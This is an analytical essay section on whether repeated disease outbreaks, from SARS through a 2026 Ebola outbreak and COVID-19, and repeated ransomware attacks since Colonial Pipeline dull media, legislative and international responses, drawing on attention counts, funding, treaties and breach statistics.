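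## Disease outbreaks from SARS to the years after COVID-19

Governments tend to spend heavily on epidemics once people are dying and much less between outbreaks, as Congress has done with hurricanes. But epidemics also cross borders, so governments negotiate with one another about them. The response to repeated outbreaks can therefore be traced from news stories to a treaty.

### Which outbreaks reached Congress

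DeLeo and colleagues compared their quarterly counts of *New York Times* stories and *Congressional Record* entries about disease with the number of people who fell ill worldwide. The data covered 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They sorted the cases into six groups and estimated whether each count rose when the number of cases in a group rose.

| Outbreak | People infected | *New York Times* | *Congressional Record* |
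|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–04 | More than 8,000 | Rose | Rose, but only by a lenient statistical test |
| H5N1 avian flu, from 2003 | Never more than 120 a year | No clear effect | Rose |
| Swine flu, 2009 | Hundreds of thousands | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Ebola in West Africa, from 2014 | About 28,600 | Rose | No clear effect |
| All other Ebola outbreaks since 1995 | More than 5,000 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
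| COVID-19, to August 2020 | Millions | Rose | Rose |

Novelty may matter more than the number of victims. SARS was a new disease, and avian flu had rarely infected people before. Ebola outbreaks had recurred since 1976, and none except the huge epidemic of 2014 had a detectable effect on either count.

However, avian flu stayed in the news for several years, so it can't have seemed new the whole time. Members of Congress probably cared about a handful of cases because experts feared the virus would start to spread between people and cause a pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues note that the slow build-up gave Congress time to prepare, for instance by revising vaccine liability laws. A few cases can therefore matter a great deal politically if they signal something much worse.

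The comparison can't show that Americans had grown used to Ebola, because it doesn't test whether the response weakened from one outbreak to the next. About two thirds of the cases in the "other Ebola" group come from one outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020. That outbreak was much smaller than the West African one, and no cases reached the United States, whereas a few had in 2014. Distance and severity could explain the weaker response just as well as repetition.

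The contrasts in the table are also less certain than they look. If the estimates are independent, the difference between avian flu and the recurrent Ebola outbreaks in the *Congressional Record* falls just short of statistical significance. So does the difference between the 2014 epidemic and the other Ebola outbreaks in the *Times*. The search terms may have affected the results too. DeLeo and colleagues searched for "avian influenza", the term an official would use, whereas a journalist would often write "bird flu". This alone might explain why avian flu seemed to get more attention in Congress than in the *Times*.

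### Panic and neglect

People who work on epidemics often complain of a "cycle of panic and neglect". Funding rises during an outbreak and falls afterwards, so laboratories lose staff and the next outbreak can spread for weeks before anyone notices. A working group convened by the World Bank drew on the phrase for the title of its 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*.

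Like Downs's cycle, this describes what happens after each alarm. It isn't evidence of habituation, because the next panic can be as strong as the last.

Foreign aid rose and fell in this way around the West African Ebola epidemic. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro (2026) report in *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* that aid from individual donor governments to Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone doubled between 2013 and 2015, then dropped quickly once the epidemic ended. French, German and British health aid to five countries affected by Ebola averaged $137 million a year from 2012 to 2019 and $95 million from 2020 to 2024.

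People give as little credit for preventing epidemics as for preventing floods. In 2012, the rare Bundibugyo species of Ebola broke out in Isiro, in the DRC. Specialists from the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a Ugandan institute already knew the virus or worked in the region, and the outbreak ended within about three months, after 59 cases. It needed no emergency appeal and got little international coverage.

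The same species broke out again in the DRC in 2026 and infected thousands of people. By then, the United States had dissolved its aid agency, USAID, whose funding for the DRC fell from about $1.2 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $715 million in 2025. The cuts may well have delayed detection, though the State Department denies that they were to blame, but two outbreaks fourteen years apart can't establish how much. Del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues call the contrast between 2012 and 2026 the closest thing to a controlled experiment in the history of epidemics. That seems too strong, because the 2026 outbreak began in a conflict zone with a mobile population of miners, and the usual field tests in the DRC didn't reliably detect Bundibugyo.

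The Trump administration cut nearly every kind of foreign aid in 2025, so the cuts were not a sign that donors had lost interest in Ebola in particular. European health aid fell most steeply in 2021, when governments had urgent problems at home. Both are examples of neglect, but their causes lie in the general politics of aid.

Some of what governments fund during a panic also survives the neglect that follows. Money left over from the American response to Ebola in 2014 helped to pay for the response to the 2018–20 outbreak, and research begun earlier produced a vaccine that health workers gave to hundreds of thousands of people. But that vaccine targets the Zaire species, which caused both of those outbreaks. *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years* (Jimenez and Nsofor, 2026) points out that scientists identified Bundibugyo in 2007 and that no vaccine for it had been approved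 when the 2026 outbreak began. Bundibugyo had caused only small outbreaks before then, and governments and companies had prepared for a repeat of the disaster that had frightened them most.

### Three Ebola emergencies and two for mpox

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an outbreak threatens to spread between countries. If repeated outbreaks had made officials less responsive, we would expect each declaration to come later in the outbreak and bring in less money than the one before. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) gives the record for the three largest Ebola outbreaks.

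| | West Africa, 2014–16 | DRC, 2018–20 | DRC and Uganda, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first confirmed or reported cases to declaration | 141 days | Almost a year | 2 days |
| Early American funding | $21 million in six months | $98 million in a year | $375 million pledged in two months |
| Emergency funding from Congress | $5.4 billion, a month after the request | None requested | $1.4 billion requested in June, not approved by July |

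The responses did not weaken steadily. The second declaration took the longest because WHO's advisers at first thought the outbreak was not a regional threat. The third was almost immediate, and early American funding grew each time.

That doesn't mean officials had become more sensitive to Ebola, because the 2026 outbreak was much larger when it was discovered. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports 246 suspected cases at the first announcement, five times as many as in West Africa in March 2014. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reported that by August WHO was calling it the second-largest Ebola outbreak ever recorded and the fastest-spreading.

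Pledges are also a poor guide to what reaches a clinic. A month into the outbreak, donors had delivered less than 10 percent of what they had promised, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Death Toll in DRC and Uganda Passes 200* (2026). By November there were 11,114 confirmed cases and 5,433 deaths, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that frontline workers still had "empty hands and empty pockets". But money alone wouldn't have solved the problem. *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an attack on one town in which armed men killed 66 people and burned down three health facilities. Three Ebola patients and 1,000 people under observation fled.

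The DRC's seventeenth Ebola outbreak still drew public attention at first. WHO Africa's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 1–15 May 2026* (2026) records a sharp peak in conversation and media attention when the country announced it. It is less clear whether that attention lasted. In *10,000 Cases and Counting… How Does Ebola End This Time?* (2026), the physician Boghuma Titanji argues that by October the outbreak was struggling for attention amid news of several wars. Titanji contrasts this with 2014, when the UN Security Council unanimously declared Ebola a threat to international peace and the United States sent nearly 3,000 troops to Liberia. Titanji blames both competing news and weaker solidarity between countries, but offers no measurements of either. Infections among Americans also contributed a lot to American concern in 2014, and KFF links those infections to the White House's growing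 involvement that year.

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, shows how much the location of an outbreak matters. WHO declared an emergency in July 2022, after the disease had spread to about 75 countries, many in Europe and the Americas, with some 16,000 cases and five deaths. In 2023, the DRC alone reported more than 14,000 suspected cases and over 600 deaths. But WHO, which had ended the first emergency that May, did not declare another until August 2024, after a new strain had begun to spread to neighboring countries.

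WHO's criteria partly explain this, since they concern international spread rather than the number of deaths. But vaccination followed the same pattern. Americans and Europeans at risk began receiving mpox vaccine in the summer of 2022, and the DRC got its first large delivery two years later.

The American government declared a national emergency over mpox in 2022 but not in 2024. This difference is weak evidence of habituation, because the United States had about 30,000 cases during the first outbreak and had found no cases of the new strain when WHO declared the second emergency. Comparing searches or headlines for the two years would also be misleading, because WHO replaced the name "monkeypox" with "mpox" in between.

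### COVID-19 waves and "pandemic fatigue"

Successive waves of COVID-19 in the United States allow a closer comparison, because the disease and the country are the same. Deaths peaked at an average of roughly 2,200 a day in April 2020 and around 2,500 a day in early 2022, during the wave caused by the Omicron variant. Most states ordered residents to stay at home during the first wave, but none did during the Omicron wave.

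Congress also did less as the pandemic continued. In March 2020 it passed an $8.3 billion emergency law two days after members introduced the bill, and DeLeo and colleagues count eleven COVID-19 laws by mid-August of that year. In March 2022 the White House requested another $22.5 billion for the pandemic, but Congress never approved it.

The official response to a similar number of deaths did fall dramatically. But by 2022 most adults had been able to get vaccinated, doctors had better treatments, and people knew more about the harm done by closing schools and businesses. Most vaccinated people faced a much lower risk than they had in 2020, so it made sense for them to accept fewer restrictions. Congress had also already spent trillions of dollars. Some of the calm was surely what Meng and colleagues would call adaptive, and we can't tell from the death rate how much was not.

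DeLeo and colleagues also suggest that people stopped reacting to individual cases and paid attention to milestones, such as 100,000 deaths. If so, this habit alone would mean that each new alarm took more cases to set off than the last. After 100,000 cases, the next milestone they mention is 1,000,000, which takes another 900,000 cases to reach.

The most heated argument was about whether the public had stopped complying. In autumn 2020, WHO's European office published *Pandemic fatigue*, a guide for governments that described a gradual loss of motivation to follow health advice as a natural response to a long crisis. The office's director, Hans Kluge, estimated from national surveys that fatigue had reached over 60 percent in some places. WHO used the idea to urge governments to listen to people, allow them safer ways to live their lives and acknowledge their hardship, not to justify giving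 up on restrictions.

Some governments had used a similar idea much earlier. In March 2020, British officials warned that people might tire of strict rules imposed too soon. More than 600 behavioral scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence.

There is evidence of some fatigue. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) analyzed surveys from 14 countries during 2020 and found that people reported less physical distancing over time but more mask wearing. This may be because wearing a mask is little trouble once people are used to it, while staying away from friends gets harder. Habit can thus weaken one protective behavior and strengthen another. Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021) compared 152 countries and found that lockdowns did less to reduce infections and deaths after about four months. However, the countries that kept lockdowns longest may have been those where the virus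 was hardest to control.

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued in the *BMJ* in January 2021 that talk of fatigue misrepresents the public. In Britain, large majorities had kept following most of the rules. Where compliance was poor, as with staying at home after developing symptoms, they thought people usually couldn't afford to comply. Blaming fatigue shifts responsibility from governments, which could pay people to isolate, to the people themselves.

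In 37 British surveys by Louise Smith and colleagues (2021), fewer than half of people with symptoms said they had isolated fully, and the rate was lower among those with dependent children or money problems. But compliance improved somewhat over the year, when fatigue should have reduced it. Some respondents will have exaggerated their compliance, but that would affect the trend only if they exaggerated more as time went on.

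The two sides are partly arguing about different things. WHO's definition concerns motivation, whereas Reicher and Drury were mostly writing about behavior, and people can be sick of the rules and still follow them. On the evidence, tiredness was real and made people less likely to keep up some demanding behaviors, but it was a poor general explanation of rule-breaking. This evidence comes from a single long emergency, so we can infer little from it about a second pandemic.

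### From SARS to the Pandemic Agreement

Outbreaks have led to several international agreements, the highest level of response. SARS killed fewer than 800 people before health workers contained it in July 2003. In May 2005, the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the revised International Health Regulations. The revision expanded what countries had to report from just cholera, plague and yellow fever to any event that might become an international emergency, and it created the formal declarations described above.

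The Assembly had asked for the revision before SARS, in 1995, after outbreaks of plague in India and Ebola in what is now the DRC. Officials worked on it for eight years without much urgency, but this gave them something to build on when SARS arrived. This fits Kingdon's view that the solution often has to exist before the crisis. The outbreaks also look like an aggregate focusing event, since several of them contributed to one agreement, though a decade is longer than O'Donovan's three-year window for floods.

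COVID-19 killed millions, but the agreements that followed took longer to reach. In December 2021, governments decided to negotiate a new treaty. They missed their original deadline in spring 2024, but that June they amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". They adopted the treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it isn't in force anywhere yet.

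Countries can't begin to ratify the agreement until they adopt its unfinished annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). The annex would set rules for how countries share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and what they get back when companies use these to make vaccines, drugs or tests. Until it is adopted, nobody can apply the agreement's most ambitious provisions, under which manufacturers would donate at least 10 percent of their pandemic products and reserve another 10 percent for WHO at cost.

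Governments were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. On 1 May the WHO (2026) announced that they needed more time. The Assembly then asked for a final text by its 2027 meeting, or possibly by December 2026, according to *PABS IGWG7 Debriefing of Informals* (2026). The ninth round of talks, in the first half of November 2026, also ended without an agreed text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target.

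### Why the annex is late

If fading attention were the main cause, governments should skip the talks, submit vague positions or drop the issue, and a frightening new outbreak should revive the talks. If the cause is a conflict of interests, the same camps should keep arguing over the same clauses, whatever is in the news.

The second description is much closer to what has happened. The African countries and an alliance of developing countries called the Group for Equity want manufacturers to sign binding contracts before they get access to pathogen data. The African proposal would also let countries or regions keep control of the data. During COVID-19, poorer countries shared samples quickly but were among the last to get vaccines. They also know that they lose their bargaining power once the data are public.

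The European Union prefers a system with several routes to access, including open databases, and opposes the standard contracts that most developing countries want, Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls their approach "transactional" and says the annex is holding the whole agreement hostage. Indonesia replied, on behalf of the Group for Equity, that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to. The advocacy group Third World Network described the same split between richer and poorer countries a year earlier, in Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2025), *Divergences persist in talks on pathogen access & benefit-sharing system*.

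Governments were already arguing over virus samples and vaccines before COVID-19. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing avian flu samples with WHO because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Governments did not agree on rules for sharing pandemic flu viruses until 2011, even though a flu pandemic occurred during the negotiations.

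The conflict continued even when public alarm was at its height. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Richer countries resisted despite the public attention. Members argued for twenty months, while the disease killed millions of people, and settled on a much narrower measure covering vaccines.

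The Ebola outbreak of 2026 was a further test because it began just as governments were extending the talks. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to them to finish the negotiations. They held further rounds in September and November and still didn't agree. Their failure is weaker evidence of habituation than it seems, since Ebola had mostly killed people in central Africa and may not have worried European governments much. An outbreak can also harden positions, because an African government whose citizens are dying without a vaccine has more reason to insist on a guaranteed share of future vaccines.

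The contents of the two agreements help explain why new rules took less than two years after SARS but have taken far longer after COVID-19, which caused far more alarm. Under the 2005 regulations, countries mostly had to detect and report outbreaks. The annex is harder to negotiate because it would settle who gets scarce vaccines and on what terms, which affects companies' profits and may determine who lives in the next pandemic.

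Other political changes have made agreement harder. The United States left WHO during this period. At the UN General Assembly in autumn 2026, governments failed to reach consensus on a declaration about pandemic preparedness and had to put it to a vote, according to Titanji. The declaration still called for them to complete the pandemic annex (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

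Fading attention probably plays a smaller part. A government has a stronger reason to accept a disappointing compromise if it fears another pandemic next year than if it has stopped worrying. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush the September round because so much was at stake. It is hard to imagine them taking that view in April 2020. But they were still attending, and they were going slowly because they cared about the details.

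The best evidence of lost momentum concerns the negotiators rather than the public. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the final stage of the talks on the main agreement, warned in September that a long negotiation loses the people "who were involved at the very beginning" (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). Some African countries could send only one or two experts to the original talks, while others sent 20 or more, so a small delegation can lose most of its knowledge when one person leaves. By November, Amprou was returning to help lead the talks on the annex.

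## Ransomware attacks since 2021

In a ransomware attack, criminals use malicious software to lock or steal an organization's data, then demand payment to unlock it or keep it private. These attacks happen every day, whereas major epidemics are usually years apart. Most attacks are also small, and animals habituate fastest to weak stimuli repeated at short intervals. Ransomware is therefore a good case for testing whether repetition dulls political responses.

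### Why Colonial Pipeline made a difference

On 7 May 2021, ransomware from a gang called DarkSide struck the business computers of Colonial Pipeline. The company's pipeline runs some 5,500 miles from refineries near Houston to the New York area (Wood, 2023, *Cybersecurity Policy Responses to the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack*). The attackers never reached the equipment that controls the flow of fuel, but the company shut the pipeline down anyway. It paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered about half of it.

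A ransomware attack shut the Colonial Pipeline, which provides roughly 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast, for six days. Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023) describes petrol shortages and an emergency declaration covering Washington, DC, and 17 states. Drivers queued for fuel, many of them panic-buying, and President Biden had to explain on television what the government was doing in response.

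The Colonial Pipeline attack closely fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The shutdown was sudden, it harmed people in one region, and officials and the public learned about the shortage at about the same time. But there had been serious ransomware attacks before. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals in 2017, and another attack crippled Baltimore's city government in 2019. Two years after the Colonial attack, Axios reported that experts were still unsure why it was the one that changed policy.

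The fuel queues probably explain much of the political response to the Colonial Pipeline attack, but the timing also helped. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, the people who promote policy proposals, rarely finish their proposals so soon before a disaster. On 29 April 2021, eight days before the attack, a task force convened by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published 48 recommendations on ransomware, including an international coalition and compulsory reporting of ransom payments.

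Much of what they wanted followed within a year:

- On 12 May 2021, Biden signed an order to improve the security of federal agencies' computers. Officials had been preparing it since Russian spies compromised the software company SolarWinds the year before.
- In May and July, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered pipeline companies to report attacks and tighten their security. The second set of rules required them to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for something more than a password, according to Offshore Technology.
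- In June, Colonial's chief executive testified in Congress, and Biden pressed Vladimir Putin to act against gangs in Russia.
- In October, the White House brought governments together for the first meeting of the Counter Ransomware Initiative.
- On 15 March 2022, Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, known as CIRCIA.

Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) traces the reporting law to both the SolarWinds and Colonial attacks, and adds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made it more urgent. The law therefore looks more like the product of an aggregate focusing event than of the Colonial attack alone.

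Americans reacted strongly to a severe attack even after years of smaller ones. This fits Gershman's model, in which people learn to ignore mild events but still react to severe ones. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that any long run of incidents weakens a country's reaction to the next.

### Change Healthcare and the British attacks of 2025

Later attacks did more damage. In February 2024, a gang called BlackCat attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that processes medical claims for much of the United States. Pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance, and hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom.

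In Britain, attackers hit the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in April 2025. At the end of August, another attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The company didn't say whether the attackers had used ransomware. The British damage estimates below come from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades cyberattacks for the insurance industry.

| Attack | Damage | Legislators' questions | What followed |
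|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Six-day shutdown; fuel shortages | Chief executive testified in both houses after a month | Pipeline rules, a reporting law and an international initiative |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Data on about 190 million people; about $3 billion in costs to UnitedHealth that year | Chief executive testified in both houses after ten weeks | Emergency advances to hospitals and doctors; a proposed rule on the security of health data |
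| British retailers and carmaker, 2025 | £270–440 million at the two retailers; £1.9 billion at Jaguar Land Rover and the firms that depend on it | MPs questioned both retailers in July | A £1.5 billion loan guarantee for the carmaker; further work on measures already planned |

The attack on Change Healthcare did more damage than the attack on Colonial, but it did not lead to a larger response. Congress held hearings, and members introduced bills on hospitals' security, but Congress passed no law comparable to the 2022 act.

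Habituation could explain this, but so could differences in how visible the harm was and when its scale was reported. Drivers saw the effects of the Colonial attack near home within days. After the attack on Change Healthcare, most patients could still get their medicine, and the worst disruption was in the accounts departments of hospitals and clinics. Eight months after that attack, UnitedHealth put the number of people affected at 100 million, and three months later it raised the figure to 190 million, so the public had no single moment to react to.

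Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Years Later* says that DarkSide got into Colonial Pipeline with one password for an old remote-access system that lacked multi-factor authentication. BlackCat similarly got into Change Healthcare with a stolen password for a remote-access system that lacked this protection. The TSA had made pipeline companies fix this weakness in 2021, but its rules didn't apply to healthcare. The response to the Colonial attack was strong but narrow, much as vaccine makers prepared for the species of Ebola that had already frightened people.

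Such attacks could still prompt governments to act after 2021, as they did in Australia. In October 2022, criminals stole data on 9.7 million current and former customers of the health insurer Medibank, weeks after a huge breach at the phone company Optus. By the end of November, parliament had raised the maximum fine for serious privacy breaches from about A$2 million to at least A$50 million. Two years later, it required larger businesses to report ransom payments. Australians had read about foreign attacks for years, but these two were the first to expose the data of so many Australians, and they came close together.

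This evidence doesn't measure public attention directly. Counting headlines and searches for each attack, as DeLeo and colleagues did for diseases, would show whether the public lost interest or only legislators did. Researchers would also have to account for how many people each attack inconvenienced, as with Hurricane Maria.

### Counting attacks and payments

It is hard to say whether attacks are becoming more common. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) collects several counts that disagree.

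| Count | Period in 2026 | Total | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims named on criminals' leak sites (Travelers) | January–September | 7,561 | Up about 40% |
| Ransomware attacks (Forescout) | January–June | 4,544 | Up 25% |
| Breach reports that American agencies published (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse) | January–June | 5,429 | Down 16% |
| Separate breaches behind those reports | January–June | 1,969 | Down about 10% |

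The security company NCC counted 1,073 ransomware victims worldwide in August 2026, the highest monthly figure of the year to that point (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026*).

Counts based on leak sites and counts based on breach reports differ mainly because they cover different victims. Gangs use leak sites to embarrass companies that won't pay, so a company that pays quickly may never appear there. Breach reports come from victims who were legally required to notify someone. Only 21 American states publish the reports they receive, and many of the breaches did not involve ransomware.

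Ransomware gangs use leak sites to name victims who refuse to pay, so the number of names can rise when fewer victims pay, even if attacks don't increase. If gangs attack 1,000 companies a year and list every one that refuses to pay, the annual list grows from 500 names to 750 when the share that pays falls from half to a quarter. Coveware, which negotiates with gangs on behalf of victims, found that the share of its clients who paid fell from 85 percent in early 2019 to 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

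Fewer victims paying can't explain the whole increase in listings in 2026. If about a quarter of victims were paying beforehand, gangs could already list the other three quarters. Even if nobody paid in 2026, the list could grow by only a third without more attacks, and it grew by about 40 percent. Coveware's clients may not be typical, and gangs sometimes invent victims, but attacks probably became more common.

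One breach can also distort a year's figures. In April 2026, attackers broke into Canvas, a teaching platform used by more than 8,000 institutions, and claimed to have data on 275 million people. Public filings confirmed about 18,400. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted the attackers' figure, which raised its total for the first half of the year from about 68 million exposures to 343 million. Depending on which figure they used, newspapers could have described the breach as one of the largest ever or as fairly small.

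Payments are easier to trace, because most victims pay in cryptocurrency and anyone can inspect the transactions. The analysis company Chainalysis put payments at $1.25 billion in 2023, $892 million in 2024 and $820 million in 2025. It usually raises its totals later, as investigators link more accounts to gangs. The 2025 figure is 8 percent below the revised 2024 total but slightly above the first 2024 estimate of $814 million.

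If more victims are refusing to pay, criminals earn less from each attack. Some of these victims can presumably restore their own files because they keep better backups. If the public worried less about ransomware for this reason, its calm would be adaptive in Meng's terms. But a hospital still has to turn patients away while it restores its files.

### Breach fatigue among customers

Most people encounter these attacks through a letter saying that somebody has stolen their data. Journalists often say people have received so many of these letters that they no longer care, and call this breach fatigue.

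Some research supports the idea. *Security Fatigue* (Stanton, Theofanos and colleagues, 2016) is based on interviews with 40 ordinary computer users about their lives online. The interviews weren't designed to study fatigue, but more than half of the participants brought up some kind of weariness. Many felt they had too many security decisions to make and nothing they did would keep out a determined hacker. That sounds more like resignation than boredom, and it was about passwords and warnings as much as breaches.

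Customers do little after a data breach. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016), a RAND Corporation survey of American adults, found that only 11 percent of those notified of a breach in the past year stopped dealing with the company, and 77 percent were highly satisfied with its response. But a single survey can't show whether people used to do more. Someone who has already changed their passwords and frozen their credit record also has little left to do when the next notification arrives.

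Others do nothing because they never heard about the breach. In *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) showed 413 Americans the breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The participants had been unaware of 74 percent of these breaches. Learning about a breach could still annoy participants, although most expected it to have little effect on them.

Repeated breaches can even make patients react more strongly. *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2015) found that a single breach at an American hospital did not drive patients away in the short run, but hospitals with several breaches over three years had significantly fewer outpatient visits and admissions. This closely resembles the pattern in O'Donovan's floods, including the three-year period. However, patients can't easily change hospitals, so some may have decided to leave after the first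 breach and taken years to do it. Poor management may also explain both the breaches and the loss of patients.

### Share prices

Share prices are a useful check on whether people are numb to breaches, because investors have a financial reason to pay attention. *The Impact of Information Security Breaches* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2011) measured how far companies' shares fell after breaches between 1995 and 2007, compared with what the wider market would predict. The losses were significantly smaller for breaches after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than for those before.

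A smaller fall might mean that investors had stopped caring, or that they had learned that breaches are common, like the imaginary person with the Gamma distribution. Suppose a breach will cost a company $100 million, whether or not investors expect it. If they had thought it nearly impossible, the company's value should drop by almost $100 million on the news. If they had given it a 30 percent chance, the value would already be $30 million lower and should drop by only another $70 million.

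Two tests could show whether investors have become numb to attacks or are pricing them accurately. Numb investors would underreact on the day an attack is announced, so the shares should keep falling over the following months as the costs emerge. They would also react similarly to serious and trivial breaches. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, found that investors did distinguish between breaches in attacks from 2005 to 2017. Shares fell significantly only when attackers took customers' financial information, and the fall exceeded the direct cost of the attack.

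Accurate pricing therefore seems the better explanation of investors' behavior, at least in these samples. But most of the attacks predate the era of large ransomware shutdowns, so the studies offer little evidence of how investors react when a factory closes for five weeks. A share price also reflects only the company's own losses. If a breach harms millions of customers who can't sue or switch, investors may be right to react little, even though voters have good reason to be angry.

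### Insurance, police raids and rules on payment

As ransomware attacks became routine, they prompted many responses, first from insurers. According to the broker Marsh, American companies paid 130 percent more for cyber insurance in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Many insurers also refused to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, which may have improved security as much as some laws did. Prices have fallen since 2023, as more insurers entered the market and customers improved their defenses.

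Insurance can also reduce pressure on politicians. Marks & Spencer recovered £100 million from its insurers, and a compensated company has less reason to demand new laws, as does a family that receives quick relief after a hurricane.

Police arrest suspects, seize servers and publish the keys that unlock victims' files. Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) added 20 government countermeasures from July to September 2026 to its tracker, which also records an operation against a gang called KillSec on 30 September. Officials do not appear to have lost interest, but gangs often recover from these operations. The FBI seized BlackCat's websites in December 2023. The gang responded by lifting its ban on attacking hospitals, and it attacked Change Healthcare two months later.

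Governments have been more hesitant to ban ransom payments. A ban would remove the criminals' income if everyone obeyed it, but a hospital that can't restore its systems may have no safe alternative to paying. American officials decided against a general ban. In 2023 all 50 members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative endorsed a milder pledge, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that institutions under "our national government authority should not pay ransomware extortion demands." The pledge doesn't cover private companies, which make up most of the victims.

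On 3 December 2026, the British government announced that it would bar public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms, and require medium and large businesses to report attacks (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). Ministers plan to put these measures into a National Security Bill, so they aren't law yet.

Martin (2026) explains in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that officials had earlier proposed making every victim report and obtain a license before paying a ransom. The new plan exempts smaller businesses and requires others only to disclose a payment after making it.

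The ban may also deter fewer attacks than ministers hope. The government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure companies it covers, and many gangs attack whoever has a weak password. If criminals can't tell who is barred from paying, the ban only lowers the average return on an attack. If a fifth of British targets are covered, and would otherwise have paid as often and as much as the rest, criminals can expect a fifth less from attacking any British target, whether or not it is covered.

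The American reporting law, CIRCIA, has moved even more slowly. It will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline. It took further comments in February 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). A shutdown of its parent department then delayed meetings with companies.

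CISA sent the CIRCIA reporting rule to the White House on 1 October, and officials there were still reviewing it on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). More than four and a half years after the law passed, only civilian federal agencies have to report attacks to CISA. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope and less paperwork. Companies had far more reason to follow the details than the drivers who had queued for petrol in 2021. When a law needs a second decision years later, its opponents get another chance to oppose it after the public has moved on.

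### The Counter Ransomware Initiative and the UN convention

The Counter Ransomware Initiative grew from 36 countries and the European Union in 2022 (Counter Ransomware Initiative, 2022) to 76 members by late 2026, including some international organizations. Members share information about attacks, help one another recover and promise not to shelter criminals. These commitments are voluntary, and members face no penalty for breaking them.

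The Counter Ransomware Initiative held its latest summit in Singapore on 16 October 2026. Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso (2026) point out in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* that, for the first time, the members published no joint statement. A year earlier, the Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025) had repeated the promise to deny criminals a safe haven. The lack of a statement may be a sign of lost momentum, but it is also harder for 76 members to agree on a text than for 37, and the American government that started the Initiative has since been replaced.

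The UN General Assembly adopted a binding treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reports that 96 countries have signed it. The United States has not signed. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and only three countries have ratified it.

The UN cybercrime treaty was not a response to the Colonial Pipeline attack. Russia proposed it, and the General Assembly voted in December 2019, before the attack, to begin work on it. Russia had never joined the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime and wanted a wider treaty that would also cover political speech. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, it got a text about hacking and fraud instead. The Russian government intends to submit the convention to parliament by the end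 of 2026, with reservations.

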